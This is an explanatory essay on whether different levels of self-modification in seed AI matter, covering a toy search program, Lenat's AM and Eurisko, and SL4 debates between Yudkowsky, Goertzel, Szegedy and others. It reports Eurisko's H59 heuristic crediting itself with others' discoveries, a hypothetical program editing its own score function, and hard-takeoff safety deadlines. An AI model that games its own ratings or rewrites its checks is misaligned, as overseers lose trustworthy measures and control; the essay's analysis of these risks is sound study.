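# Levels of self-modification in seed AI, and whether the distinctions matter

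## Seed AI and the parts of itself it could change

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to start with modest ability and raise it by repeatedly improving its own design. Programmers write the first version, and the program then does a growing share of the work on itself. Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own parameters, methods, code or hardware, whether or not the change helps. Recursive self-improvement is the case where each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Since 2001, proponents and critics of seed AI have argued about whether changes to different parts of a system differ in kind or only in degree, and whether the difference matters.

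The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced to a mailing list a half-finished web document also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". In *Re: AI*, a reply from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term. Rob Harris answered that he had seen it about eight months earlier on a philosophy list, where he took it for a flashy name for artificial life. Yudkowsky replied that he had published it before then, but that the artificial-life people might have reinvented it with another meaning. The 1998 announcement is about six months older than the thread Harris remembered, which supports Yudkowsky's claim to have published the term earlier.

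Yudkowsky's 1999 definition is based on ability: a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself, then uses its improved intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) instead defines a seed AI by its purpose, as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky added that the approach brings no benefit until the system already has some intelligence to apply. Even then, the young AI could work only on small parts of itself, and the programmers would have to give it clear measures of success. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong has a stricter definition, which requires a seed AI to rewrite its source code "without human intervention".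 The supervised early stages in Yudkowsky's account would hardly qualify. A definition by purpose is easier to work with because it covers the system from its first day, whatever it later manages to change.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has drifted further. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists definitions from 1965 to 2026, and some of the newest describe an AI system that designs its own successor, or just a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs. Neither requires a running program that alters itself, which was the subject of the seed AI debate.

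The reasoning behind seed AI is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong because, as J. S. Hall pointed out, if humans can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit. Good's machine also wouldn't need to modify itself, since it could build a separate machine. A seed AI redesigns itself and starts far below human level, so it matters much more which of its parts it can change.

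### A search program in six lines

A very small program is enough to show what the parts are. Suppose a machine has a dial that takes any whole number x, and every setting has a score. The scores form two hills. One peaks at x = 20 with a score of 10 and the other at x = 70 with a score of 30, and on either hill the score drops by one point for each unit away from the peak. The hills meet in a dip at x = 35, where the score is −5. As a formula, score(x) is the larger of 10 − |x − 20| and 30 − |x − 70|. The program has no map of any of this. All it can do is try a setting and read off the score:

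```
x = 12
s = 5
repeat:
    candidate = x + random whole number from -s to s
    if score(candidate) > score(x):
        x = candidate
```

The program starts at 12, where the score is 2. If the first random number is +4, it moves to 16, which scores 6. If the next is −3, it stays at 16, because 13 scores only 3. It soon reaches 20 and stays there, because every other setting within five units is worse, so it never finds the hill that is three times as high.

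The text in the box is source code, the form in which people write programs. The program itself is the set of instructions in the four lines from "repeat" down. Data are the values that the instructions read and write, such as x and s. The computer stores both instructions and data in memory as patterns of bits, and they differ in how it uses them. A parameter, such as the step size s, is a value that tunes how the instructions behave.

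The chip can't run this text directly. An interpreter, which is itself a program, reads the source code and carries out each instruction. (A compiler instead translates the whole text in advance into machine code, the numeric instructions that the chip executes.) The interpreter, the operating system and the hardware are the program's substrate, the layers it runs on.

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses experience to adjust the values or methods a system works with. The six lines become a learning algorithm if x is a weight in a neural network instead of a dial setting, and the score is the network's accuracy. A weight is one of the many numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

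The last three lines also form a small modification procedure, the part of a system that proposes changes to it and decides which to keep. The comparison in the fifth line is the procedure's acceptance test.

### Five changes

The mildest change is to the current solution, x. The program makes this change all the time, since that is how it searches. A new x alters the score and which settings are within reach, but leaves the step size, the rule and the test as they were. The effect can still be large. If someone sets x to 40 by hand, the otherwise unchanged program climbs to 70 and triples its final score. In a larger system, the equivalent of x is content, meaning the knowledge and learned methods that the system holds, as distinct from the machinery that uses and improves them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, made the same distinction with an example from the brain. Genes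 carry a limited amount of information for wiring up the hippocampus, which then encodes a lifetime of memories.

Raising the step size s from 5 to 40 lets the program reach settings up to 60 from the small peak at 20, and those from 51 to 60 score better than 10. Ten of the 81 possible steps are therefore useful, so each try has about a one in eight chance of escaping the small hill. But at x = 69 only a step of +1 improves the score, and the program now draws it once in 81 tries on average instead of once in 11. At any step size, the program chooses steps without regard to earlier results, so it can't exploit the fact that its last three moves to the right all improved the score.

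The program as written never changes s, and its acceptance test couldn't judge such a change because it only compares dial settings. To compare step sizes of 5 and 40, a programmer could wrap the six lines in an outer loop that runs the search for a thousand tries with each step size and keeps the one with the higher final score. From a start at 12, a step size of 5 always ends on 10 and a step size of 40 almost certainly ends on 30. The search for a good x is work at the object level, on the outside task, while the search for a good s is work at the meta level, on the methods for doing the task. But the outer loop has its own way of proposing changes and its own test, and those stay fixed until somebody adds a third loop around the second. Recursive self-improvement needs some way for the procedure that makes the improvements to improve itself. Seed AI's proponents had in mind the example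 of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that modified its own heuristics (rules of thumb).

Changing the rule for proposing steps requires new source code. Suppose the new rule repeats the last step that worked and goes back to random steps when that fails. On the slope from 40 up to 70, six of the eleven possible random steps are wasted, and the climb takes more than twenty tries on average. A program that finds +3 and repeats it makes the climb in ten tries. A much more sophisticated rule might fit a line to past scores, or work out the formula and jump straight to 70. But no proposal rule can get a worse setting past the acceptance test.

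Seed AI depends most on the part of the system that chooses which changes to try. Yudkowsky described biological evolution as design-and-test without intelligence, because mutations are random, changes happen at the lowest level of the genome, and the unit tested is the whole organism. The six-line program uses about as little intelligence. He argued for seed AI on the grounds that a system with any intelligence should use it to choose its changes.

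The acceptance test determines what counts as progress. If it is loosened to accept settings up to two points worse, the program can leave the peak at 20 and, given long enough, cross the dip, but it will also keep moving after it reaches 70. If it is loosened to five points, it accepts every proposal, because no step of five units or fewer can lower the score by more than five points, and the search moves at random. Changing the test doesn't improve the proposals, but it does determine which later ones are accepted, including, in a program that edits its own code, proposals to change the test again.

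The last part the program could change is its interpreter. A version that runs ten times faster allows ten times as many tries per second, but if the program is stuck at 20, the extra tries fail too. Yudkowsky made this point about optimizing compilers, which speed up a program without improving its organization. Changing how the interpreter reads the source code is far more drastic. If it treats ">" as "less than", the program walks downhill from 12 and never stops, even though its source code is the same. Every other program on that interpreter changes as well.

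Biology has a similar bottom layer. The genetic code maps 64 codons, the three-letter units of DNA, onto 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so it has more codons than it needs. Yet reassigning one would wreck nearly everything complex organisms have built on the old mapping, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Evolution cannot coordinate those changes, but a designer who can plan might. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a plan for an AI to begin in a programming language called Flare and later switch to machine code of its own making.

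### Is the distinction important?

For every scheme of levels, including AI researcher Ben Goertzel's three kinds of self-modification, people ask whether the distinctions matter. This combines three separate questions, and a person could answer yes to any one of them and no to the others.

It is unclear whether the levels can be defined independently of a particular design. In the toy program, the step size is a parameter and the step rule is code. Suppose a table of eleven probabilities replaces both, one for each step from −5 to +5, all starting at one in eleven. Shifting weight onto the positive steps then gives the program a new rule, one that favours moving right, without editing any instructions. If s is instead deleted and the number 5 typed directly into the fourth line, changing the step size means changing the source code. To the interpreter, all of the source code is data. It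 might work better to define the levels by role rather than location, according to whether a change affects only the current answer or also how the system makes later changes. This works for the six-line program, but it is less clear how it would apply to a system that stores its methods as content, where learning a new fact and learning a new way to learn may use the same mechanism.

The toy program is a poor guide to whether deeper changes yield more, because it has only one number to find and none of its gains helps with the next. In it, moving x to 40 gains twenty points and a faster interpreter gains none. The more interesting claims are about systems whose gains build on each other. According to the Alignment Forum wiki's entry on recursive self-improvement, plain self-improvement gives a linear series of gains, while a system that improves its own ability to improve gets exponentially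 more from each step. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* instead describes returns that shrink logarithmically at each level but may multiply across some thirty sublevels.

An AI that starts at 100 on some scale and gains 10 percent per round reaches about 11,700 after fifty rounds. If it gains 10 points in the first round and half as much in each round after that, it never reaches 120. Which case applies depends on how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find, and that can't be determined from a definition of levels.

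Deeper changes may be more dangerous. Suppose the toy program could edit its score function so that every setting counted as 1,000. It would then record that score without moving the dial, and its acceptance test would not reject the change. Yudkowsky thought it cautious to assume that an AI will understand its own goal system and be able to alter it at will, and he advised designers not to rely on the AI lacking programming skill. In his *Milestones* message, he also tied a safety deadline to a particular depth of change. The structure for what he called Friendliness, meaning behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them, had to be complete by the time the AI began working in machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself.

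But suppose the dial controls a chemical plant and the score counts only output. An ordinary change to x, the shallowest kind, could then cause a leak without altering any code. The danger of a change also need not match the improvement it brings, since an edit that breaks the acceptance test improves nothing and may still be the worst one the program ever makes.

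## Eurisko and the first seed AI plans, 1976 to 2001

Something close to that happened in Eurisko, which grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics. The program began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and 243 heuristics for making new concepts out of old ones. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and another was to look for extreme examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM got from union to addition and then to multiplication, whose inverse gave it divisors. Looking for numbers with very few divisors then led it to the primes.

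After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as a definition of numbers that are both odd and even. The share of new concepts that were good, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat blamed the heuristics, because he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. Adding a few new ones by hand raised the hit rate slightly. AM could add concepts, but it couldn't write new heuristics or change the ones it had.

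### Heuristics that revise heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to store heuristics in the same form as concepts, so that they could work on each other. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the result, calls each stored item a unit, which is a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for what kind of thing it is, what damage it does and who created the unit. Another slot, Worth, holds a rating from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's rating started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop the weapon.

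A heuristic is also a unit. Its slots hold a quick test for whether it might apply, a slower test for whether it does, and the actions to take if so. Eurisko picks a topic, picks a task from that topic's ranked list, runs the heuristics that look relevant, and then reviews how the task went. Because heuristics are units, the task can be to improve one.

Lenat gives the example of a heuristic labelled H12. It had a good record, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with a good record, so Eurisko made a copy of H12 whose quick test joined its conditions with OR instead of AND. The copy passed the quick test much more often but the slower test no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main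 connective of any slot. Most of these were too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The rule against replacing AND with OR became permanent.

After making a bad edit, Eurisko became slightly better at choosing edits. The six-line search program needed a separate loop for each level, but Eurisko had a single pool of heuristics that worked on everything, including the heuristics themselves.

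Lenat concluded that there was no point in separating metarules, the rules that operate on other rules, from ordinary ones. He thought a category should exist only if it brings some advantage. "Unfortunately for my philosophy", he wrote, Eurisko then defined the category of metarules on its own. It kept the category because running a metarule on other rules took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Lenat's explanation was that the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts with a rule in order to test it. Every metarule still worked on ordinary concepts as well. The distinction between object level and meta level in Eurisko is therefore real, but it depends on what a rule is working on at the time, and its main practical effect is on how long testing takes.

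Eurisko could also edit its own source code, with much poorer results. Lenat used Interlisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and Eurisko had units for 200 common Interlisp functions and about half of its own functions. Lisp has a fast equality test called EQ and a more thorough one called EQUAL. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and went through its code swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Changes to the control code, which runs the main loops, went worse. Lenat had stored this code as units so that the program could modify it, but he reported that modifying it "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

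### The Traveller contests

Eurisko's best-known result comes from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 design parameters with roughly ten values each, so there are something like 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet can contain up to a hundred. Lenat had never played the game. He typed in 146 units for the game's concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its early changes were random, and the later ones followed the rules it had built up. The work took 1,300 hours of computer time and, according to Johnson, some 10,000 battles.

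The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the rival sank 50 of Eurisko's ships over four exchanges of fire but had only one of its own left. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

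Much of this success came from gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged this and thought that little of what the program found would apply to real naval design.

The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first. In 1981 Eurisko had formed a "nearly extreme" heuristic, which recommends going close to the limit on a design choice without reaching it. The organizers published the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the contest, which Lenat said would not have been enough time for the program in its first year. But the heuristic still applied, and it quickly led to a ship with almost no defence that filled a key role in the new fleet. What Eurisko learned in 1981 seems to have sped up its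 work in 1982, but Lenat doesn't report a run from scratch under the 1982 rules, so it's hard to know by how much.

Lenat put the credit for the win at about 60% his and 40% Eurisko's. He left the program running overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked, so his judgment helped determine which heuristics survived. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, and himself with recognizing the good ones it had undervalued and catching errors that would have wasted huge amounts of time. The 60/40 split is his impression, not a measurement. A run without his morning edits would be much stronger evidence of what the program could do alone.

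### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly rose almost to the top of the Worth scale. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see why it was doing so well. On close inspection, they found that whenever a new conjecture got a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it was credited with other heuristics' finds. Johnson described it as a heuristic that "in effect, had learned how to cheat". This required no intention to cheat, because Eurisko produced many variants and its ratings favoured one that happened to exploit them.

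This was hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another bug needed no fix. Eurisko produced a heuristic that recommended eliminating every machine-written heuristic, and it was one of the first eliminated because it was machine-written itself.

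H59 suggests that shallow changes can be dangerous too. Writing a name in a slot is an edit to data, about as shallow as a change can be, but it corrupted the acceptance test because the test relied on that slot. Lenat's protected code guarded against a deeper change, in which a heuristic rewrites the safeguard itself. He doesn't describe any case where that happened.

### Why the programs worked and why they stalled

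In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown gave the central role to representation, meaning how the form in which a program stores its ideas relates to their content. As Lenat explained in a 1983 paper, AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts with small edits to that code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that such edits often produced useful concepts, even though AM made them without any understanding of what the code meant. Lenat admitted that, seen this way, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page,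 and small edits mostly stopped producing anything useful.

Heuristics had this problem from the start. In the early versions, each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions, and many slots held more than a page of code. When these heuristics edited each other, the results were terrible. Over six years, Lenat split the big slots into many specialized ones, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old editing operations then began to produce good heuristics again. Eurisko also learned to propose new slots itself. When the slot for the parts of a microchip filled up with dozens or hundreds of entries, Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

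On this account, the depth of a change matters less than whether what the program is changing is divided into small pieces with known purposes. The experiments with source code are consistent with this, since Eurisko succeeded only with functions that Lenat had stored as units. It could access the large, opaque blocks of code just as easily, but almost any change to them introduced a bug.

Ken Haase at MIT, who had partly reimplemented both programs, accepted the point about representation. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he added that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts as raw material for more discoveries. AM's jump from sets to numbers depended on a heuristic named CANONIZE, which converted all lists of the same size into one standard list. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognize only a few built-in kinds of structure, and its own output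 had none of them, so it ran only once. Haase's explanation bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than Lenat's does, because it is about whether one gain can lead to the next. Haase's own program, Cyrano, had a version of CANONIZE without this defect, but Cyrano had not yet got far enough to show the benefit.

Neither explanation was well tested. Lenat conceded that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the programs whose success he was explaining. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. According to *Lenat's creativity* (1993), Lenat had by then decided that both programs had failed as creative discovery systems. He had moved on to Cyc, a project that relied on a much larger store of knowledge.

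Much of Eurisko stayed fixed while its heuristics changed. Lenat wrote the basic editing operations, such as generalizing, combining and mutating, and didn't expect new ones to turn up often. Eurisko could in principle change its control code, but every edit caused bugs, so the version that worked was the one Lenat wrote. It could not change the protected code. Eurisko did affect its substrate, mostly for the worse. It overwrote some of Lisp's basic data objects, which destroyed the environment it ran in, and Lenat had trouble preventing this.

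The Alignment Forum wiki calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That is a fair description of its mechanism, as the H12 episode shows, but too generous about its results. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko produced 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

For about forty years almost nobody could check these claims against the code, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In late 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found the files in an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's computers. White_Flame adds in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run Eurisko on a revived version of Interlisp "with almost no changes". This shows that Eurisko was a working program, but it doesn't reproduce the Traveller wins or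 H59. The files come from Lenat's Stanford account, while the Traveller runs took place on Xerox machines, so the recovered version may lack heuristics that the program had built up there. The evidence for what Eurisko achieved is still mainly Lenat's own account.

### Yudkowsky's three stages

Yudkowsky's plans kept Eurisko's method but gave it a much smaller role. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* presented a design for a seed AI. In a message to a mailing list in May 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) relied on a seed AI to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than humans. The milestones he posted in August 2001 to SL4, the mailing list where much of the argument about seed AI took place, were based on the design document "General Intelligence and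 Seed AI".

The early milestones in Yudkowsky's message have nothing to do with self-modification. The parts of the AI must first work separately, then work together to produce one thought that the programmers planned in advance. Later the AI has to form concepts without help. The programmers might build a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is obviously useful, to see whether the AI forms it again. The hardest test on this track is forming the concept "number". (AM had produced something that Lenat called numbers, but by a trick that worked once.) Meanwhile, heuristics improve other heuristics in the background, as in Eurisko, without deliberate thought. As the AI's thoughts get better, they take over jobs from small pieces of Flare code.

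Yudkowsky divided the whole effort into three stages:

- Stage I is the attempt to reach general intelligence, and self-modification during it is unintelligent.
- Stage II is self-modification that uses general intelligence. The AI comes to understand its own design and drops into machine code.
- Stage III brings the AI's skills up to human level, especially its design skills, or adds computing power, until it reaches the Singularity.

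These stages differ mainly in how well the AI understands and can redesign itself, not in how deep a layer of its software it can change. Eurisko already had access to all of its own code, but its method still belongs in stage I because it understood so little of what it was editing. Stage III may add hardware, but it opens up no deeper layer of the software. Instead, the AI becomes a more skilled designer, and Yudkowsky expected the human work by then to look more like teaching than programming. Only the move from source code to machine code is plainly a change in depth, and it comes after the AI has enough general intelligence to work on its own design. The stages also overlap, since the AI starts trying to modify itself deliberately before its capacity for deliberation is complete.

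Ordering the stages by understanding makes sense given Eurisko's record with its control code. This ordering also moves most of the difficulty into general intelligence, which nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this, guessing in February 2002 that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% for making it self-improving and 10% for making it Friendly.

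### Safety before machine code

Lenat's protected block of code worked because Eurisko couldn't get around it. An AI that understands its own design and rewrites itself in machine code might, so Yudkowsky wanted the safety design to be part of the AI's goals. For the same reason, he wanted the machinery for Friendliness complete by a deadline tied to machine code and creative self-modelling. Only the machine-code condition is about depth of self-modification. He thought programmers could complete the machinery during stage I, though it would have little real content until the AI knew more.

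He set a stricter requirement for a hard takeoff, which he defined as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and continues until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. Friendly AI had to be finished by the time a hard takeoff began, or the AI at least had to have the goal of a "controlled ascent", which means holding back its own rapid improvement until its programmers are ready.

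Yudkowsky warned against identifying a hard takeoff with any of the stages. It might begin when the AI first modifies its own code, or at the end of stage II, but neither event defines it. He guessed that it would come after the AI had humanlike intelligence but well before it was the equal of a human. For safety, he wanted designers to assume that it could start in stage II or even stage I. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but didn't know which of them were necessary. An AI might take off without an ability that humans may need in order to think, because AIs have advantages that humans lack.

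This makes the machine-code deadline look too late. If a takeoff could begin in stage I, a team that finished the structure of Friendliness just before the AI dropped into machine code might already be too late. Yudkowsky did say that the structure should ideally be complete much sooner. A deadline based on depth has the advantage that programmers can tell when an AI starts writing its own machine code, but it's much harder to tell how well the AI understands itself.

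## Goertzel's three kinds of self-modification and the objections of 2002

A safety deadline tied to machine code makes most sense if writing machine code differs in kind from whatever the AI was doing before. Six months after Yudkowsky posted his milestones, members of SL4 argued over whether self-modification comes in distinct kinds at all. Ben Goertzel, whose small team was building an AI system called Novamente, had divided it into possibilities A, B and C. In a thread titled "Seed AI milestones", he agreed that this division was crude and hid many smaller differences. He still saw a qualitative difference between three cases, which he described as three sorts of brain. Yudkowsky quoted the list when he replied on 27 February 2002:

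- A brain like ours keeps its low-level learning algorithms and its basic way of storing knowledge, but learns new high-level methods of learning and of representing knowledge.
- An "uber-brain" can alter its neurons, for example by inserting new neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons) or by changing how well the neurons conduct.
- A brain that can rebuild itself at the molecular level replaces its neurons with entirely different structures.

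In a message that June, Goertzel gave the example of people who read many mathematical proofs and pick up which strategies tend to work in which situations, even though the books rarely spell this out. An ordinary brain can do this, and its neurons still strengthen and weaken connections by the same rules as before. Coffee does alter the neurons, though very mildly, since caffeine blocks one of the brain's chemical signals. Learning to read does far more for a person than coffee does, so a change to a deeper layer need not have a bigger effect.

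Yudkowsky thought the important distinction was between ordinary learning and the two more drastic cases, altering neurons and rebuilding them. He called learning weak self-improvement, in which the process doing the improving keeps roughly the same power. He called the other two strong self-improvement, which increases that power too. He described the difference between altering neurons and rebuilding them as the difference between "consciously modifying cognitive content, and consciously modifying source code".

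That last reading doesn't fit Goertzel's list very well. A neurotransmitter is part of the brain's machinery. The brain's content is what it has learned, which Goertzel had already covered under the ordinary brain. On a computer, adding a neurotransmitter would be more like changing a few lines of the code that simulates neurons, and rebuilding the brain would be like replacing all of that code.

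The word "consciously" may indicate what Yudkowsky had in mind, because he had also ordered his three stages by how much intelligence goes into the changes. But someone who decides to learn a better way of studying is consciously changing content, which is ordinary learning on Goertzel's list. Goertzel sorted changes by the part of the system they alter, while Yudkowsky seems to have sorted them partly by how the system chooses them.

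### What universality rules out

After Yudkowsky's reply, Christian Szegedy (2002) objected that the distinction was "far from clear" to him. He thought Goertzel had mixed up conditions on the substrate with conditions on the abstract structure running on it. This is a fair complaint, because the two can change separately. The six-line search program can move to a faster chip without any change to the search, and its step rule can be rewritten without changing the chip. Goertzel defined ordinary learning by what happens to a brain's methods, but the other two cases by what happens to its cells. A brain that replaced every neuron with a silicon part doing the same job would therefore count as the most drastic case, even though it would think exactly as before.

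Szegedy then argued that the difference must be either that one system can do something another can't, or that it can do the same thing more efficiently. He ruled out the first because almost every reasonably complex system is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A universal one can run any program that any other computer can run, given a description of that computer. On this view, a person with ordinary neurons could work out everything a rebuilt brain would think, given enough time and paper.

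Suppose the rebuilt brain carries out a billion simple instructions per second, and a person with a pencil carries out one every ten seconds. The person would then need 10 billion seconds, or about 317 years, to reproduce one second of the rebuilt brain's thinking. In general, if a slow system can imitate each step of a fast one in at most c times the time the fast system needs, it can complete any task the fast system can in at most c times the time. Universality therefore limits how large the fast system's advantage can be, but in this example the limit is a factor of 10 billion.

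The three kinds of self-modification might still differ in efficiency. To show this, Szegedy said, Goertzel would need an exact description of some relevant tasks, a measure of how efficiently a system performs them, and a demonstration that the three kinds differ on that measure. The demonstration is the hard part because it requires a lower bound, a proof that a task takes at least a certain amount of time on a given system. Doing a task in an hour shows only that an hour is enough. Proving that it takes at least an hour requires ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of.

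Szegedy called this almost impossible for most systems and most tasks. He admitted he was not a real expert in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. But he thought significant results of this kind would have caused enough hype among complexity theorists for him to have heard about them.

He was probably right that no such theorem existed. Lower bounds are easy to prove for very limited systems, though. The six-line program needs at least six tries to get from 40 to 70 with a step size of 5, because each try moves it at most five units, but it can get there in one try with a step size of 40. The proofs get hard once a system can write any program, which is the case that matters for seed AI. Engineers also don't need a proof to choose between two versions of a program. If a programmer times them and finds that one is a hundred times faster, that is useful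 to know, even if some undiscovered method would close the gap. It was reasonable to ask Goertzel for mathematics, because he had said that he could formalize the different kinds of self-modification mathematically, "Maybe next month!", but the kinds could still differ enormously in practice without anybody being able to prove it.

A bigger weakness of the argument from universality is that it shows only that a suitable program exists for the system to run, while a seed AI also has to find that program using the methods it already has. The six-line program stays at 20 forever, even though the computer running it is universal. Similarly, an AI that can't change its low-level learning algorithm might never learn some method that its hardware could easily run. Changing the algorithm would then let the AI achieve something it otherwise never would, however long it ran.

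Szegedy's argument therefore counts against the claim that deeper self-modification makes new things computable, but not against the claim that it brings new things within reach of a particular system. The argument also allows for huge differences in the resources required.

### Novamente's schemas

Goertzel gave rough figures for those drawbacks in his plan for Novamente, which Samantha Atkins (2002), another member of SL4, quoted in a reply on the same day. In the first self-modification experiments, Novamente would leave its C++ source code alone and instead rewrite its schemas, the programs that controlled how it thought. The schemas would be written in Sasha, a high-level language named after the team's late collaborator Sasha Chislenko. Goertzel expected a schema in the first version to run about 100 times slower than the equivalent C++ program, and he had a design that he thought would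 reduce the gap to about 10 times. He considered even that slowdown well worth accepting, because editing schemas would help keep the system's complexity manageable.

Eugene Leitl, whom Atkins was answering, thought this was a mistake. He argued that a self-improving system needs more computing resources while it is getting started, so being nonchalant about "losing touch with bare metal" (the hardware itself) sounded very wrong to him. He also doubted that people could write a general intelligence by hand. There is a limit to how complex a system one person can build, and in his view a team's limit isn't dramatically higher. He asked whether there was any reason to expect better results than Lenat's.

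Leitl had a point about speed, but how far it applies depends on whether a schema is slow because it performs many operations or because each operation takes a long time. Novamente could change the number of operations by editing the schema, but making each operation faster would usually require changing the interpreter.

Suppose a schema has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. If it reads down from the top, it needs 500,000 checks on average. If it starts in the middle and keeps halving the part where the name could be, it needs about 20. At the 100-fold slowdown, those 20 checks take as long as 2,000 checks in C++. The improved schema is still 250 times faster than a C++ program that reads from the top, so here the speedup from editing the schema is much larger than the slowdown.

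Some tasks can't be sped up by finding a better method. Adding up a million unrelated numbers requires reading every one, and a schema that does this one by one will be 100 times slower than C++ however Novamente edits it. If Sasha had a fast built-in routine for adding lists, a schema edit could call it, but the programmers would have to supply the routine in advance. Otherwise someone has to speed up the interpreter or translate the schema into machine code. The planned improvement from 100 times slower to 10 was work of this kind, which Goertzel's team would do themselves.

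The effect on the whole system also depends on how much of the work the schemas do. If they did 1% of the work and C++ code did the rest, a 100-fold slowdown of the schemas would roughly double Novamente's running time, and a 10-fold slowdown would add only 9%. If the schemas did half the work, Novamente would take about 50 times as long with the 100-fold slowdown and 5.5 times as long with the 10-fold one. Schemas were supposed to take over more of the system's thinking as it learned, so the overall slowdown would grow if the experiment succeeded.

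For a seed AI, the number of useful changes it finds per week matters more than its speed. Suppose testing a C++ edit takes a minute and testing a schema edit takes 100 minutes. In a week, Novamente could test about 10,000 C++ edits or 100 schema edits. If one C++ edit in a million is an improvement, and one schema edit in a thousand, a week of C++ editing yields 0.01 improvements on average and a week of schema editing yields 0.1. Schema editing finds more improvements whenever its edits are more than 100 times as likely to help. With the faster version, they need only be more than 10 times as likely.

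These odds are made up, but Eurisko succeeded with small, labelled pieces of code and failed with its control code, which suggests that the real gap could be large. Eurisko is only one program, and Lenat never measured the odds in this form, but the evidence favours Goertzel's position over Leitl's.

Leitl's own proposal also kept programs from running directly on the hardware. In a message from May 2000, quoted by Matt Gingell (2000), he suggested starting with a population of mutation functions, small machine-code programs that alter other programs, and letting them operate on one another. This is recursive, much as Eurisko's heuristics are. But most random machine code crashes, and Leitl didn't trust any operating system to contain it, so he wanted to run everything inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. A virtual machine that imitates a chip instruction by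 instruction also slows everything down. Leitl (2000) argued that evolution often beats human designers on small problems, such as laying out a compact circuit on a reprogrammable chip, but conceded that it did not yet scale to very complex tasks.

Atkins thought Leitl was confusing two jobs. People, and perhaps some layers of a self-modifying AI, need clear and powerful concepts to work with, even if the result runs slowly. Making that result fast is a separate job, much the same for AI as for any other software, and computers can do most of it automatically. She wrote that conflating the two had "killed many a project", and that a later stage could recover at least some of the lost speed.

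If she was right, the change that goes deepest into the software may require the least intelligence. An ordinary compiler rewrites a program into machine code without understanding its purpose. Yudkowsky's point that optimizing compilers leave a program's organization alone leads to the same conclusion. It is another reason to doubt that the move to machine code is a good marker for a safety deadline, although he was thinking of machine code that the AI creates itself.

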